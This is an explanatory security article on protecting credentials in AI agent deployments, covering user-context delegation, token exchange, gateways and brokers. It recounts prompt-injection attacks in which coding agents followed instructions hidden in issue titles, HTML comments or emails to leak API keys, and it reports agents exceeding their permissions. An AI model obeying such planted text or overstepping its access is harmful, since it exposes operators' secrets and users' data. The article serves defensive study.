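This was a danger even without agents. In February 2024 GitHub Security Lab reported that a stranger's pull request to AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, could run test code in a workflow that held keys for OpenAI, Azure and Bing. A few added lines of code could have sent the keys to another server. The maintainers removed the trigger that allowed this ten days after the report. If a workflow runs an agent, an attacker may be able to obtain the keys without submitting any code, by putting instructions to the agent in the title of an issue.

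In 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University demonstrated this on three widely used coding agents. They called the method "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the results:

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review followed instructions in the title of a pull request. It ran commands, extracted credentials and published them as a security finding or in the workflow's log.
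- Google's Gemini CLI Action followed instructions in an issue and its comments, and revealed a full API key. Guan's own account, which ThreatCluster reproduces, says that the agent posted the key publicly on GitHub.
- GitHub's Copilot Agent followed instructions in an HTML comment, which people do not see on the normal page. The attack got past a filter on environment variables, a scan for secrets and a firewall. A project member first had to assign the issue to Copilot, whereas the other two agents started automatically.

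The stolen data left through GitHub, so a firewall that blocked every other site would not have stopped it. The companies confirmed the findings and paid bounties of $100 (Anthropic), $1,337 (Google) and $500 (GitHub). Anthropic rated its flaw as critical and blocked one command. Google added warnings to the system prompt, and GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the design. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still had the same tools after the change. He also said the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle with different instructions, though he had not tried a full attack since the fix.

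#### How many workflows have the flaw

Fendley and colleagues, including Guan, then searched for the same weakness across 112,568 GitHub workflows. Their software looked for ways an outsider's text could reach an agent, worked out which tools the agent could use and tried to complete an attack. It found 4,174 workflows that an attacker could hijack. Among the examples they list, the most common result was stolen credentials. The team ran the attacks on private copies with fake secrets, so these were also demonstrations.

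*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer. It examined 13,392 workflows that use AI and manually confirmed that 496 were exploitable. The two studies used different samples and definitions. Wang and colleagues left out workflows with an effective check that stops outsiders from starting the agent, while Fendley and colleagues also considered attacks in which a project member starts it. Not all of the 496 are cases of key theft. Most would let an outsider change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, and about 62% involved running a command or tool.

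Neither number is a count of real attacks. Wang and colleagues cite one case, known as Clinejection, that seems to have gone further. Instructions in an issue and a tampered build cache together compromised a project's release workflow and made it possible to publish an unauthorised package.

#### Closing the route in a workflow

The most direct protection is to control who can start the agent. Wang and colleagues found that only 21 of 1,033 ready-made AI components for GitHub workflows had a setting that explicitly controls this. OpenAI's own repository for Codex had a workflow that let any GitHub user start an agent and placed the text of each new issue in the agent's prompt. OpenAI acknowledged the report. Operators should check this setting in each workflow, including for a wildcard that admits everyone.

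A project whose agent answers strangers' issues cannot shut strangers out, but it can run the agent with no secrets that its tools can read and with only the permissions the task needs. Wang and colleagues also recommend checking the agent's output against a fixed list before another program uses it. If the task is to choose a label, for example, the workflow should accept only labels that already exist. The check matters because in 419 of their 496 cases the outsider's influence reached a later script through the model's answer.

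They also suggest giving the agent only an issue number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This separates the stranger's words from the operator's instructions, but the model still reads those words, so it is a weaker defense than removing the secret. Telling the model to ignore malicious instructions is weaker still, because the same model reads both that warning and the malicious instructions.

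*GitInject* describes how a workflow can load a configuration file in a pull request as high-priority instructions for the agent. A safer workflow loads the agent's configuration from the project's main branch, which outsiders cannot change without approval.

Attackers can also get around human approval. Fendley and colleagues describe attackers who hide instructions in parts of an issue that people do not see, or who submit harmless text and replace it after a project member has checked it. An edit between the approval and the agent's run is therefore a sign to look for in the logs. The workflow should show the project member any hidden text, save the version they approve, and give the agent that copy.

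## Why a shared service identity widens the damage

An attacker who can steer an agent does not always need its provider key, because the agent can use its own access to linked services on the attacker's behalf. The damage then depends on whose permissions the agent acts with. The assistant for 200 employees has one service identity in the document store and the mail system, so anyone who controls the assistant has wider access than any single employee.

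### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a short paper of 1988. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare collected statistics on how customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code. To let the compiler save them, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory.
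2. The company's billing file was in the same directory.
3. Users could name a file to receive debugging output from the compiler. One user gave the name of the billing file.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed it. The compiler overwrote the billing records.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files, somebody would have had to update the check for each new one, and some users might have had good reason to write in that directory.

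Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output.

The parts of this story correspond closely to those of the assistant:

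| Tymshare | The assistant |
|---|---|
| Compiler | Agent program |
| Permission to write anywhere in one directory | Service identity in the document store and mail system |
| User who runs the compiler | Employee, or an outsider whose email the agent reads |
| File name given for the debugging output | Document or address that the model puts in a tool call |
| Billing file | Document that the employee may not open |
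| Operating system, which checks the compiler's permission | Document store, which checks the assistant's account |

The assistant is harder to fix than the compiler. The Tymshare user typed the file name into a field meant for it, whereas the model picks a document after reading text from several people, some of whom may be hostile. The compiler also had the user's authority available but no way to select it, while the assistant has only its own authority in the document store.

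The flyto-core flaw was an example of the same problem, because it let a caller make the program send the operator's key to the caller's own server.

### How OWASP classifies the problem

OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models includes *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which covers applications that can do damage when a model's output is wrong or manipulated, whatever the cause. Its examples fall under excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

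Two of the examples concern permissions. In one, a tool that only needs to read a database connects under an account that can also change and delete records. In the other, a tool meant to read the current user's documents connects with "a generic high-privileged identity" that can open everyone's files. The assistant's document search has the second problem. Making its account read-only would protect the documents from changes, but an employee could still use the search to read a colleague's files.

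OWASP recommends running such tools in user context with the minimum privileges necessary, and having the linked service, rather than the model, authorize actions. With a service identity, the linked service cannot do this properly because the only account it can check is the assistant's. The document store may apply its rules correctly and still release a salary file to the wrong person.

Excessive agency rose to third place in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP compared experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents for that edition. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said the experts and the incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

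OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. Its third entry, identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), also covers authority that an agent picks up while it works. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarizes the entry as leaked credentials that let agents operate "far beyond their intended scope". *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that accidentally passes along its powerful GitHub token when it hands a task to a coordinating agent with fewer privileges. An attacker can then ask the coordinating agent to delete a private repository or make it public.

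Agents can also carry credentials from one session to the next, a pattern listed in *OWASP ASI03*, a glossary entry from the vendor PointGuard AI. This is a risk even for an agent that works in user context. If the assistant kept an employee's token in memory after finishing a task, the next employee's request might use it.

### The attacker's reach

The difference between the two arrangements can be written in terms of sets. Let $R_1$ to $R_{200}$ be what each of the 200 employees may do in the linked services, such as opening a certain document. Let $S$ be the agent's own secrets and whatever they open, and let $T$ be what the current task requires. Under a service identity, an attacker who controls the agent can reach

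$$R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \cdots \cup R_{200} \cup S$$

In user context, while the agent works for employee $i$, the attacker can reach

$$R_i \cap T$$

The first formula gives a minimum for an assistant that can do, on each employee's behalf, anything that employee is allowed to do. Administrators often grant more because opening the whole document store is easier than working out the union. The second formula assumes that the agent's tools cannot read its secrets. If they can, the formula must include $S$ again. If one of those secrets lets its holder act as any employee, the attacker's reach is as wide as before.

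Suppose the 200 employees form 20 teams of ten. The document store has 2,000 documents that everyone may read, plus 1,000 for each team that only its members may read. One employee asks the agent to summarize the latest supplier contract and mail the summary to a colleague. The contracts are in a folder of 40 documents, all of which the employee may read.

| What the attacker can reach | Service identity | One employee's permissions | Those permissions cut down to the task |
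|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 22,000 | 3,000 | 40 |
| Mailboxes to read | 200 | 1 | 0 |
| Addresses to send mail to | Any | Any | 1 |
| The agent's own secrets | All | None, if tools cannot read them | None, if tools cannot read them |

Switching from a shared service identity to one employee's permissions cuts the number of documents an agent can reach by a factor of about seven and the number of mailboxes by a factor of 200. The reduction is larger for mailboxes because employees have access to some of the same documents but not to each other's mailboxes, so using the employee's permissions helps most where the data is private.

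It also makes direct prompt injection much less useful to an employee, who can now get only what they could open themselves in the linked services. Indirect injection is still dangerous because the attacker gets the permissions of whichever employee the agent is working for. Sotiropoulos describes EchoLeak, an exploit in which instructions hidden in an email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data using the victim's permissions.

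The defence against this is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. In an example from OWASP, an assistant that summarises a person's email can also send messages, so a malicious email can get it to forward sensitive information to the attacker. Limiting the assistant to that person's own permissions would not prevent this, because the person is allowed to send mail. Summarising only requires read access, and without permission to send, the assistant could not forward anything by email.

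Deciding what the task requires is hard because the model usually works out the steps as it goes. The program has to set the limits before the model reads any outside text; otherwise, the attacker can influence them.

### Callers, thefts, logs and revocation

Sharing one identity has four separate effects, and a fix for one may do nothing about the others.

Any caller inherits the agent's full authority, which can cause harm even without an attack. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's guide, gives the example of an agent that collects confidential legal correspondence about a customer while preparing for a meeting with them. The employee who asked may have had no right to see the correspondence and may not have expected the agent to retrieve it. A system prompt telling the model to respect each department's files would help with honest mistakes, but an attacker may be able to get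 the model to ignore the instruction.

A single theft can expose several linked services. The assistant's server holds credentials for the model provider, the document store and the mail system, and anyone who can use its shell can probably take all three. The documents and messages may contain more passwords. According to Adversa AI, attackers stole OAuth tokens in August 2025 from Drift, a chatbot owned by Salesloft. Within ten days they had used the tokens to reach more than 700 organisations, and they searched the exported customer records for cloud keys and passwords.

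The Drift attackers took tokens for hundreds of customer connections from one storage system. Separate identities therefore give little protection against theft if their credentials are stored together. An assistant that replaced its service identity with 200 stored personal tokens would have this weakness, and so does an AI gateway that stores many keys.

The linked services' logs record only the agent's account, not the employee who made the request. The agent can record the employee's name in its own log, but a thief who uses a stolen credential directly bypasses the agent. If the agent logs in as an employee instead, the employee appears to have done whatever the agent did. Snyk, a security company, calls an agent's lack of a distinct identity the "attribution gap". Closing it requires logs that name both the employee and the agent.

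Revoking a shared credential cuts off everyone who relies on it. The response to the Drift theft disabled all of Drift's connections to Salesforce worldwide on 20 August 2025. Replacing the assistant's document store credential would interrupt up to 200 people's work, which gives the operators a reason to wait until they are sure of a theft. If the assistant ran in user context, they could end one employee's session immediately, though they would still have to revoke everything if the attacker controlled the server.

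### The LiteLLM breach of October 2026

In October 2026 an attacker used a leaked key to an agent platform to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, the open-source AI gateway. LiteLLM's root-cause analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traces the breach to 27 May, when a configuration file containing the master key to the company's Agent Platform was added to a public repository. The platform was an experimental system whose agents proposed code changes on GitHub. Staff soon noticed the leak, overwrote the file's history and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

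On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used it to enter the platform and extract the GitHub token the platform used for its proposals. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and nobody had limited its scope, so it gave the attacker control of all the project's repositories. GitHub also did not require a second login factor before sensitive actions, because it treats tokens of this kind as having already passed that check.

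This was a person's token and not a service account's. But the platform used it much as the assistant uses its service identity, and anyone who got into the platform could get the owner's authority. The attacker then took these steps, according to Wang and the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026):

1. Late on 10 October, the attacker added code to temporary branches of internal repositories. This started automated workflows that sent out the secrets available to them, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of the runs minutes later.
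2. With other stolen tokens, the attacker searched several internal systems for more credentials, mainly provider keys.
3. The attacker tried to make the release system take its code from a lookalike repository. The approval rules blocked the change, so on 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to override them.
4. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Normally the approval has to come from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to speed up releases.
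5. The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI quarantined it at 13:23.

Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reported that the release contained malware that stole cloud credentials, developer secrets and AI provider keys. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026), but the number of victims may be much lower because automated systems can download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

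Wang notes that the attacker could have removed the approval rule for releases with the owner's token alone. LiteLLM believes the attacker used separate tokens to make the audit log look less suspicious. In response, the company removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it knew to be safe, and began revoking all tokens for internal systems and outside vendors.

Revoking the master key in May would have prevented this sequence. A narrower GitHub token would also have reduced the damage, but how much depends on what it allowed. The attacker got the engineers' tokens by adding code to temporary branches. A token that could only do that in the main repositories might still have allowed this step, but one limited to a repository with no secrets in its workflows would not have. Overriding the release system's rules required the owner's authority.

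### The case for a service identity

Some jobs, such as a nightly rebuild of the assistant's search index, have no signed-in user whose permissions they could use. If the job ran under the account of the employee who set it up, the index would include only what that person can read, and the job would stop when they left the company.

Hardy's compiler also needed some authority of its own, because it had to write to a statistics file that users should not be able to change. Tymshare's mistake was to give the compiler write access to the whole directory. Hardy proposed that the compiler keep its own authority over that one file and use the user's authority to write the debugging output.

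A shared account is also simpler to run. With two linked services, the assistant needs only two credentials. Acting for each employee separately could take 400 grants of access, and the operators would have to handle those that expire or that employees withdraw. Some linked services may not let the assistant act for a user. In a small team whose members are all allowed to read the same documents, a shared account can reach hardly more than any one member can, so the extra work would mainly improve the logs.

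An agent's credential can name both the employee and the agent, as token exchange allows. This reconciles two recommendations that seem to conflict: Adversa AI's that every agent have its own identity instead of inheriting a person's session, and OWASP's that agents work in user context.

The assistant could therefore keep a service identity that can only read documents for the nightly index, and handle employees' requests in user context. But the index would contain text from all 22,000 documents, so each search has to leave out the ones the employee may not read. Otherwise, every caller could again reach all the documents through the index.

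## Making the agent act for an authenticated user

An agent works in user context when it acts with the identity and permissions of the authenticated person who made the request. If an employee may not open a salary file, the document store also refuses the agent while it works for that employee. OWASP gives the example of a tool that reads someone's code repository. The person should log in to the repository through OAuth, and the tool should receive only the minimum scope it needs. User context protects documents and mail well, but it protects the provider key less because the key belongs to the company rather than any one employee.

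### From sign-in to log entry

For the assistant with 200 employees, the operators would need to set up five steps:

1. Authenticate the caller and fail closed. The chat page sends the employee to the company's sign-in service and passes the request on only if it receives valid proof of who they are. If the sign-in service is down or returns an error, the page refuses the request.
2. Bind the session to that person. The agent program keeps the verified identity where the model cannot change it. A message claiming to come from the finance director must have no effect on it, and neither must anything the model writes in a tool call. Each employee also needs separate conversation history, memory and cached search results.
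3. Obtain a short-lived token for each linked service. The token identifies the employee and the assistant, and works only for that service.
4. Let the linked service decide what the employee may do. The model can ask for any document, but the document store checks the employee's permissions before it releases one.
5. Record the employee and the agent together, both in the agent's own log and in the linked service's.

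Step 3 can also fail open. Suppose the operators keep the old service identity on the server as a backup, and the program uses it whenever it cannot get a token for the employee. An attacker who can cause that error then gets the service identity's wider access. The operators should delete the old credential, and the program should report the error to the employee and stop.

Step 4 has to happen on every request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in the US, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical customer support agent that checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling component the agent uses. The agent still relies on its earlier "allow" decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new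 check.

Group chats complicate step 2 because several people see the answer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the digital identity standards body OpenID Foundation, found no popular protocol for agents shared by people with different permissions. Its general advice is to keep an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output. In a channel with five employees, the assistant should therefore retrieve only what all five may read, $R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \cdots \cap R_5$. If it used only the permissions of the person who asked, it could show a manager's files to the whole channel.

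### Token exchange

Token exchange is the usual way to carry out step 3. It is an OAuth procedure that swaps one token for another, usually narrower, one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define the request and the reply. The company's authorisation server, the system that issues its tokens, handles the exchange. If an employee called Maria asks for a summary of the supplier contract, it could work as follows:

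1. When Maria signs in, the authorisation server issues a token about her. A field called "may_act" can name the assistant as a program that may act for her.
2. Before the document search, the agent program sends the authorisation server Maria's token (the subject token) and a token that identifies the assistant (the actor token). It also names the document store as the target and gives the scope it wants.
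3. The authorisation server validates both tokens, checks that the assistant may act for Maria and applies the company's policy. It can refuse the request or grant a smaller scope.
4. The server returns a new token, and the agent program sends it to the document store with the search.

The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of named fields. Decoded, it might look like this:

```json
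{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://documents.example.com",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant@example.com" },
  "scope": "contracts.read",
  "nbf": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796115900
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What the document store does with it |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The authorisation server that issued the token | Checks the signature against this server's public key |
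| aud | The audience, meaning the service the token is for | Rejects a token meant for another service |
| sub | The subject, here Maria | Applies Maria's permissions |
| act | The actor, here the assistant | Applies any extra limits on the assistant and records its name |
| scope | The kind of access | Refuses anything except reading contracts |
| nbf, exp | Start and expiry, in seconds since 1970 | Rejects the token outside these five minutes |

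The document store defines which scopes exist. If it offers only a general read scope, the token gives access to all 3,000 documents Maria may read, not just the 40 in the contracts folder. In *Back to the Future*, a post for NIST, Fisher (2026) points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions than a fixed list of scopes.

The program should request a separate token for each linked service. Jones and colleagues explain that a token for several services grants every requested scope at all of them. Maria's task requires reading documents and sending mail, but a single token with the scopes "read" and "send" for both services would also let the assistant read her mail.

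A short lifetime matters because the exchange does not tie the new token to the old one. If Maria leaves the company and the operators cancel her sign-in token, tokens already issued from it may remain valid until they expire. Jones and colleagues include examples that last one minute and one hour. If the new token lasts five minutes, the document store might accept the assistant's requests for up to five minutes after Maria loses access. For a longer task, the assistant has to repeat the exchange, and if Maria's own token has expired by then, she has to sign in again.

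The authorisation server should also make the agent program authenticate itself before any token exchange. Otherwise, anyone who steals one of Maria's tokens could exchange it for tokens to other services.

The exchanged token is normally a bearer credential, so a thief can use it until it expires. Fisher recommends sender-constrained tokens, for example using Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which requires the program to prove with each request that it holds a particular private key. A token copied from a log is useless without that key. But if the assistant's shell tool can read both the token and the key, DPoP adds little protection.

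### Delegation and impersonation

The example token expresses delegation, in which the assistant keeps its own identity and represents Maria. Without the "act" field, the same token would express impersonation, and the document store would treat the assistant as Maria herself. The two arrangements could produce these log entries for the same search:

```
Delegation:     09:02  maria@example.com via assistant@example.com  read  contracts/acme.pdf
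Impersonation:  09:02  maria@example.com                            read  contracts/acme.pdf
```

Suppose the log shows that Maria's account opened 300 files in one minute. With delegation, the security team can see at once whether the assistant opened them, and can block the assistant without locking Maria out. With impersonation, they have to ask her or search the assistant's own log, which an attacker who controls the server may have changed. Delegation also lets the document store apply stricter rules to the assistant than to Maria, such as a ban on deleting files, even ones she owns.

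The authorisation server can limit an impersonation token's scope and lifetime in the same way, so impersonation does not necessarily give an attacker wider access. Its main drawback is that it loses the record of who acted.

Many agents impersonate their users without any token exchange. Fisher describes employees who give an agent their password and developers who run an agent on their own computer under their own account. South also counts agents that operate a web browser as a person would, because the website can hardly distinguish their clicks from the user's.

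Operators should inspect a real token before they rely on delegation. If the program sends only Maria's token, the result can only be impersonation. If it sends both tokens, the authorisation server's policy determines whether the new token names the assistant. The linked service must also write both names to its log. If it ignores the "act" field, it will record only Maria.

#### When one agent hands work to another

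If the assistant passes part of a task to a second agent, the authorisation server can record both agents by nesting one "act" field inside another. The outermost field names the agent now acting. Jones and colleagues require services to ignore the earlier agents when deciding on access, so the inner fields are only a history.

That delegation history may be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* argues that if an implementation does not sign each step separately, somebody with two or more genuine tokens could combine their steps into a chain that never happened. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, notes that existing specifications do not represent delegation consistently across token types. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, reports that NIST and industry guidance both regard the lack of a standard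 format for delegation chains as an obstacle for companies. None of this is a reason to delay delegation for an assistant that works alone. A company with several cooperating agents should keep the authorisation server's record of each exchange and use it in investigations.

### The provider key still belongs to the company

Acting for the user works with the document store because every employee has permissions there. The model provider has no permissions set for Maria, so the assistant can't exchange her token for access to the model. If the provider's API key remains in an environment variable, the assistant's shell tool can still print it.

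The five steps make some thefts harder. A working sign-in check would have kept METR's attacker away from the agents. If somebody has pasted a key into a document, narrower read permissions limit the assistant to copies that the current employee could already open. If a key does appear in a reply, the log shows which session and employee were involved. None of these steps helps once a thief has copied the key and calls the provider directly.

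If the provider offers personal keys, a company could instead get one for each employee. A leaked key could then be traced to one person, and the company could revoke it without interrupting the other 199 employees' work. But if the assistant stored all 200 keys, one break-in could expose them all, as with stored personal tokens.

### A budget for each employee behind a gateway

An AI gateway can connect user context with the company's single provider key. South describes how a gateway can check a token that names the user and the agent, then replace it with the plain API key that an older service expects. South also suggests enforcing budgets and limits on the rate of calls as written policy, so that nobody has to approve each call. Combined, the two ideas would work like this for the assistant:

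1. The agent program obtains a token with Maria as the subject, the assistant as the actor and the gateway as the audience. It sends this token with each model request.
2. The gateway checks the signature, audience and expiry, and refuses the request if any check fails.
3. The gateway looks up Maria's budget, say $20 a month, and sets aside the highest amount the request could cost. If too little is left, it refuses the request.
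4. The gateway removes Maria's token, adds the provider key and sends the request to the provider's address, which the caller cannot change.
5. When the reply arrives, the gateway works out the actual cost, charges it to Maria and releases the rest of the amount it set aside.

If step 3 didn't set money aside, an attacker could send hundreds of requests at once, before the gateway had recorded the cost of the first.

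With 200 employees, these budgets add up to $4,000 a month. A thief who copies Maria's gateway token can spend only what remains of her $20, and only until the token expires. At the average rate in the METR theft, $1,200 an hour, $20 would last one minute. An attacker who controls the assistant's server could collect the tokens of everyone who uses it, but still could not spend more than the $4,000.

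The budgets depend on the gateway getting Maria's identity from a signed token. If the agent program instead wrote her name in a header, anyone who controlled the program could write another employee's name and spend that employee's budget. If the gateway gave each unknown name a new budget, they could also invent employees.

This works only if no copy of the provider key remains on the agent's server. The budgets apply only to calls that pass through the gateway, so they would not limit a thief who stole the provider key from the gateway itself.

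### Agents that run when nobody is signed in

The nightly rebuild of the search index runs under its own service identity. Its token lists the job as the subject and has no "act" field.

This identity should have much narrower permissions than the assistant's old one. The rebuild has to read documents and write to the index, but it doesn't need mail or a shell. It should run separately from the chat assistant, because its account can read all 22,000 documents, and an attacker who got its credential through the assistant's shell could read them too. The operators can also set the document store to accept the account only during the hours when the job runs.

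A job like this may not need an agent. For repetitive tasks, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organisations to consider other solutions, which may carry less risk. An ordinary program that copies text into an index does not follow instructions planted in that text.

South describes SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs identities, and its companion software SPIRE. Together they can issue a job a short-lived identity document and replace it automatically, so the job does not need a stored key to prove its identity. This works best on infrastructure the company controls, because the system has to verify where the job runs. An outside service may not accept the document.

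#### Tasks for an absent employee

Some scheduled jobs serve one person. Suppose Maria wants a summary of her unread mail every Monday at 6 a.m. The job should have access only to her mailbox, but she is not there to sign in when it runs.

Token exchange allows for this with a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new access tokens after the original expires. Jones and colleagues note that an authorisation server does not typically issue one in an exchange but can when the user is absent. A refresh token can last much longer than five minutes, and 200 of them in one place would be as attractive to a thief as the tokens stolen from Drift. The company should store them where the agent cannot access them and limit each to reading mail.

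For riskier actions, the job can ask for approval through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent sends a request to the identity provider, the company's sign-in service, which prompts Maria on a device she has registered. The agent can do other work while it waits. If she approves, the identity provider issues a token for the action. If she is asleep, the action waits or the request expires, and the program must treat an expired request as a refusal.

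South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. The Monday job sends one message, so its credential for sending mail could allow only one. Expiry alone is a weak limit because a program could send thousands of messages in five minutes.

Every unattended identity needs a named owner and a review date, because nobody will notice a sign-in problem if the job outlives its purpose. South distinguishes revoking an agent's current credentials from removing its identity. A revoked agent may still have a registration and permissions that somebody could use again, so operators should delete those too when they retire a job.

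### When the agent is deceived

A common objection to user context is that a deceived agent still holds all of the user's rights. For example, Maria might ask the assistant to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to collect her contracts and send them away. If the assistant follows them, every request will carry a valid token in her name, so the document store will accept it.

This objection is correct about indirect prompt injection, but user context still stops many direct attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. If the agent acted in the insider's user context,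 the deletion would fail because the insider has no right to delete logs.

The remedy for indirect injection is again to limit the agent to what the task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything it might do there. For Maria's summary of the supplier contract, the program could request one token for reading the contracts folder and another for sending a single message to the colleague she named, both before the model reads anything. A hidden instruction to send the contract to a stranger would then fail, although the assistant could still write a misleading summary or include something from another contract.

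If the mail system does not offer so narrow a permission, the agent program can check the recipient itself, as long as ordinary code does the checking and the model cannot change the approved address. OWASP also suggests limiting how often an assistant can send mail, which would not prevent a leak but could make it smaller.

#### Asking the user to approve

Another option is to have Maria confirm certain actions, but this works only if the requests are rare. South gives the example of a marketing agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds. Nobody could review them all, and people who get too many prompts start to approve them without thinking. Fisher compares this with attacks in which a thief who already has someone's password sends login prompts to their phone until they tap "approve".

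Operators should decide in advance which actions need approval, and the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns against leaving that decision to the agent. It would be sensible to require approval when the assistant sends a document outside the company, but requiring it each time the assistant opens a file Maria is allowed to read would produce too many prompts. CIBA lets an agent attach a message explaining its request, but a deceived model could write a reassuring one, so ordinary code should fill in the prompt with the actual recipient and attachments from the tool call.

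### What NIST and the NCSC advise

NIST has so far mainly collected views on the subject. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper that asks how companies should identify agents, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposal is based on the premise that agents should be identifiable instead of running anonymously under shared credentials. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

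Fisher's post of 27 August draws on those comments but gives more definite advice. Fisher warns against sharing credentials with agents, giving them long-lived API keys or broad access, and relying too heavily on human approval. The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Fisher thinks OAuth and SPIFFE are a good starting point for companies, but that consumer services are harder because they may not be able to tell an agent from a person who has shared a password with it. NIST plans to publish more material.

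Guidance that the NCSC co-wrote in May recommends giving each agent a distinct, cryptographically verifiable identity, using credentials that expire when a job is complete, and checking authorisation for each request. As an example of excessive access, it gives a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's. The NCSC's own summary, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, tells organisations never to give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

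On 20 August the NCSC added interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre counts API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and signed-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if something went wrong. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials it needs for the task, short-lived where possible. DIGIT adds that the identity should distinguish the agent from human users. A delegation token does this, unlike an impersonation token. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

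The May guidance also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that reads 200 people's mail would not meet that standard, even with every step above in place. To follow the guidance strictly, a company would have to keep the assistant out of the mail system and the confidential folders, at least at first.

### What the platforms offer

Companies do not have to build all of this themselves. South names Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Okta's identity management for AI among the products that treat an agent as a separate kind of account. These products are meant to let administrators find, approve and audit agents much as they manage employees' accounts. Fisher also describes vendors building agent registries, agent credentials and ways to delegate a user's rights.

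Giving each agent a separate account provides only part of the user context, because an agent can still use even a well-managed account on behalf of all 200 employees. Before choosing a product, a buyer should therefore check that it can issue a token naming both the employee and the agent, and that the company's linked services accept such tokens and log both names. According to South, products from different vendors also work together only to a limited extent.

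South found that the Model Context Protocol standardises how an agent logs in to a tool server, but does not fully standardise how that server then logs in to a service such as Salesforce or GitHub. Many servers use custom methods. As a result, even when an employee signs in correctly and the agent presents a token with both names, the tool server may contact the service with one shared key. Operators can detect this in the service's log, where every employee's requests will appear under the same account.

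## Keeping the key out of the agent's reach

Whether the assistant's tools can read the provider key depends on where the operators keep it. Having each of the 200 employees sign in does not hide it. The operators can put the key in the agent program's process, have a secrets manager supply it at run time, or have a credential broker add it to requests outside the agent. The broker protects the key best, but a broker server often holds many keys, and in late 2026 attackers were searching the internet for such servers.

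### Three designs, step by step

When the API key is in the agent's process, the agent reads it from an environment variable or configuration file and includes it in the header of each model call.

A secrets manager changes how the key arrives, but not how the program uses it:

1. An operator stores the key in the secrets manager and gives the server permission to fetch it.
2. When the agent program starts, it proves its identity to the secrets manager, usually with the server's cloud identity, and receives the key.
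3. The program writes the key into the header and sends the request, as before.

With a credential broker, the program never receives the key:

1. An operator stores the key with the broker, together with the address it is for.
2. The agent program builds a request with no key in it, or with a placeholder.
3. The broker, which runs outside the agent's sandbox, receives the request and checks where it is going.
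4. The broker adds the key, sends the request to the provider and passes the reply back.

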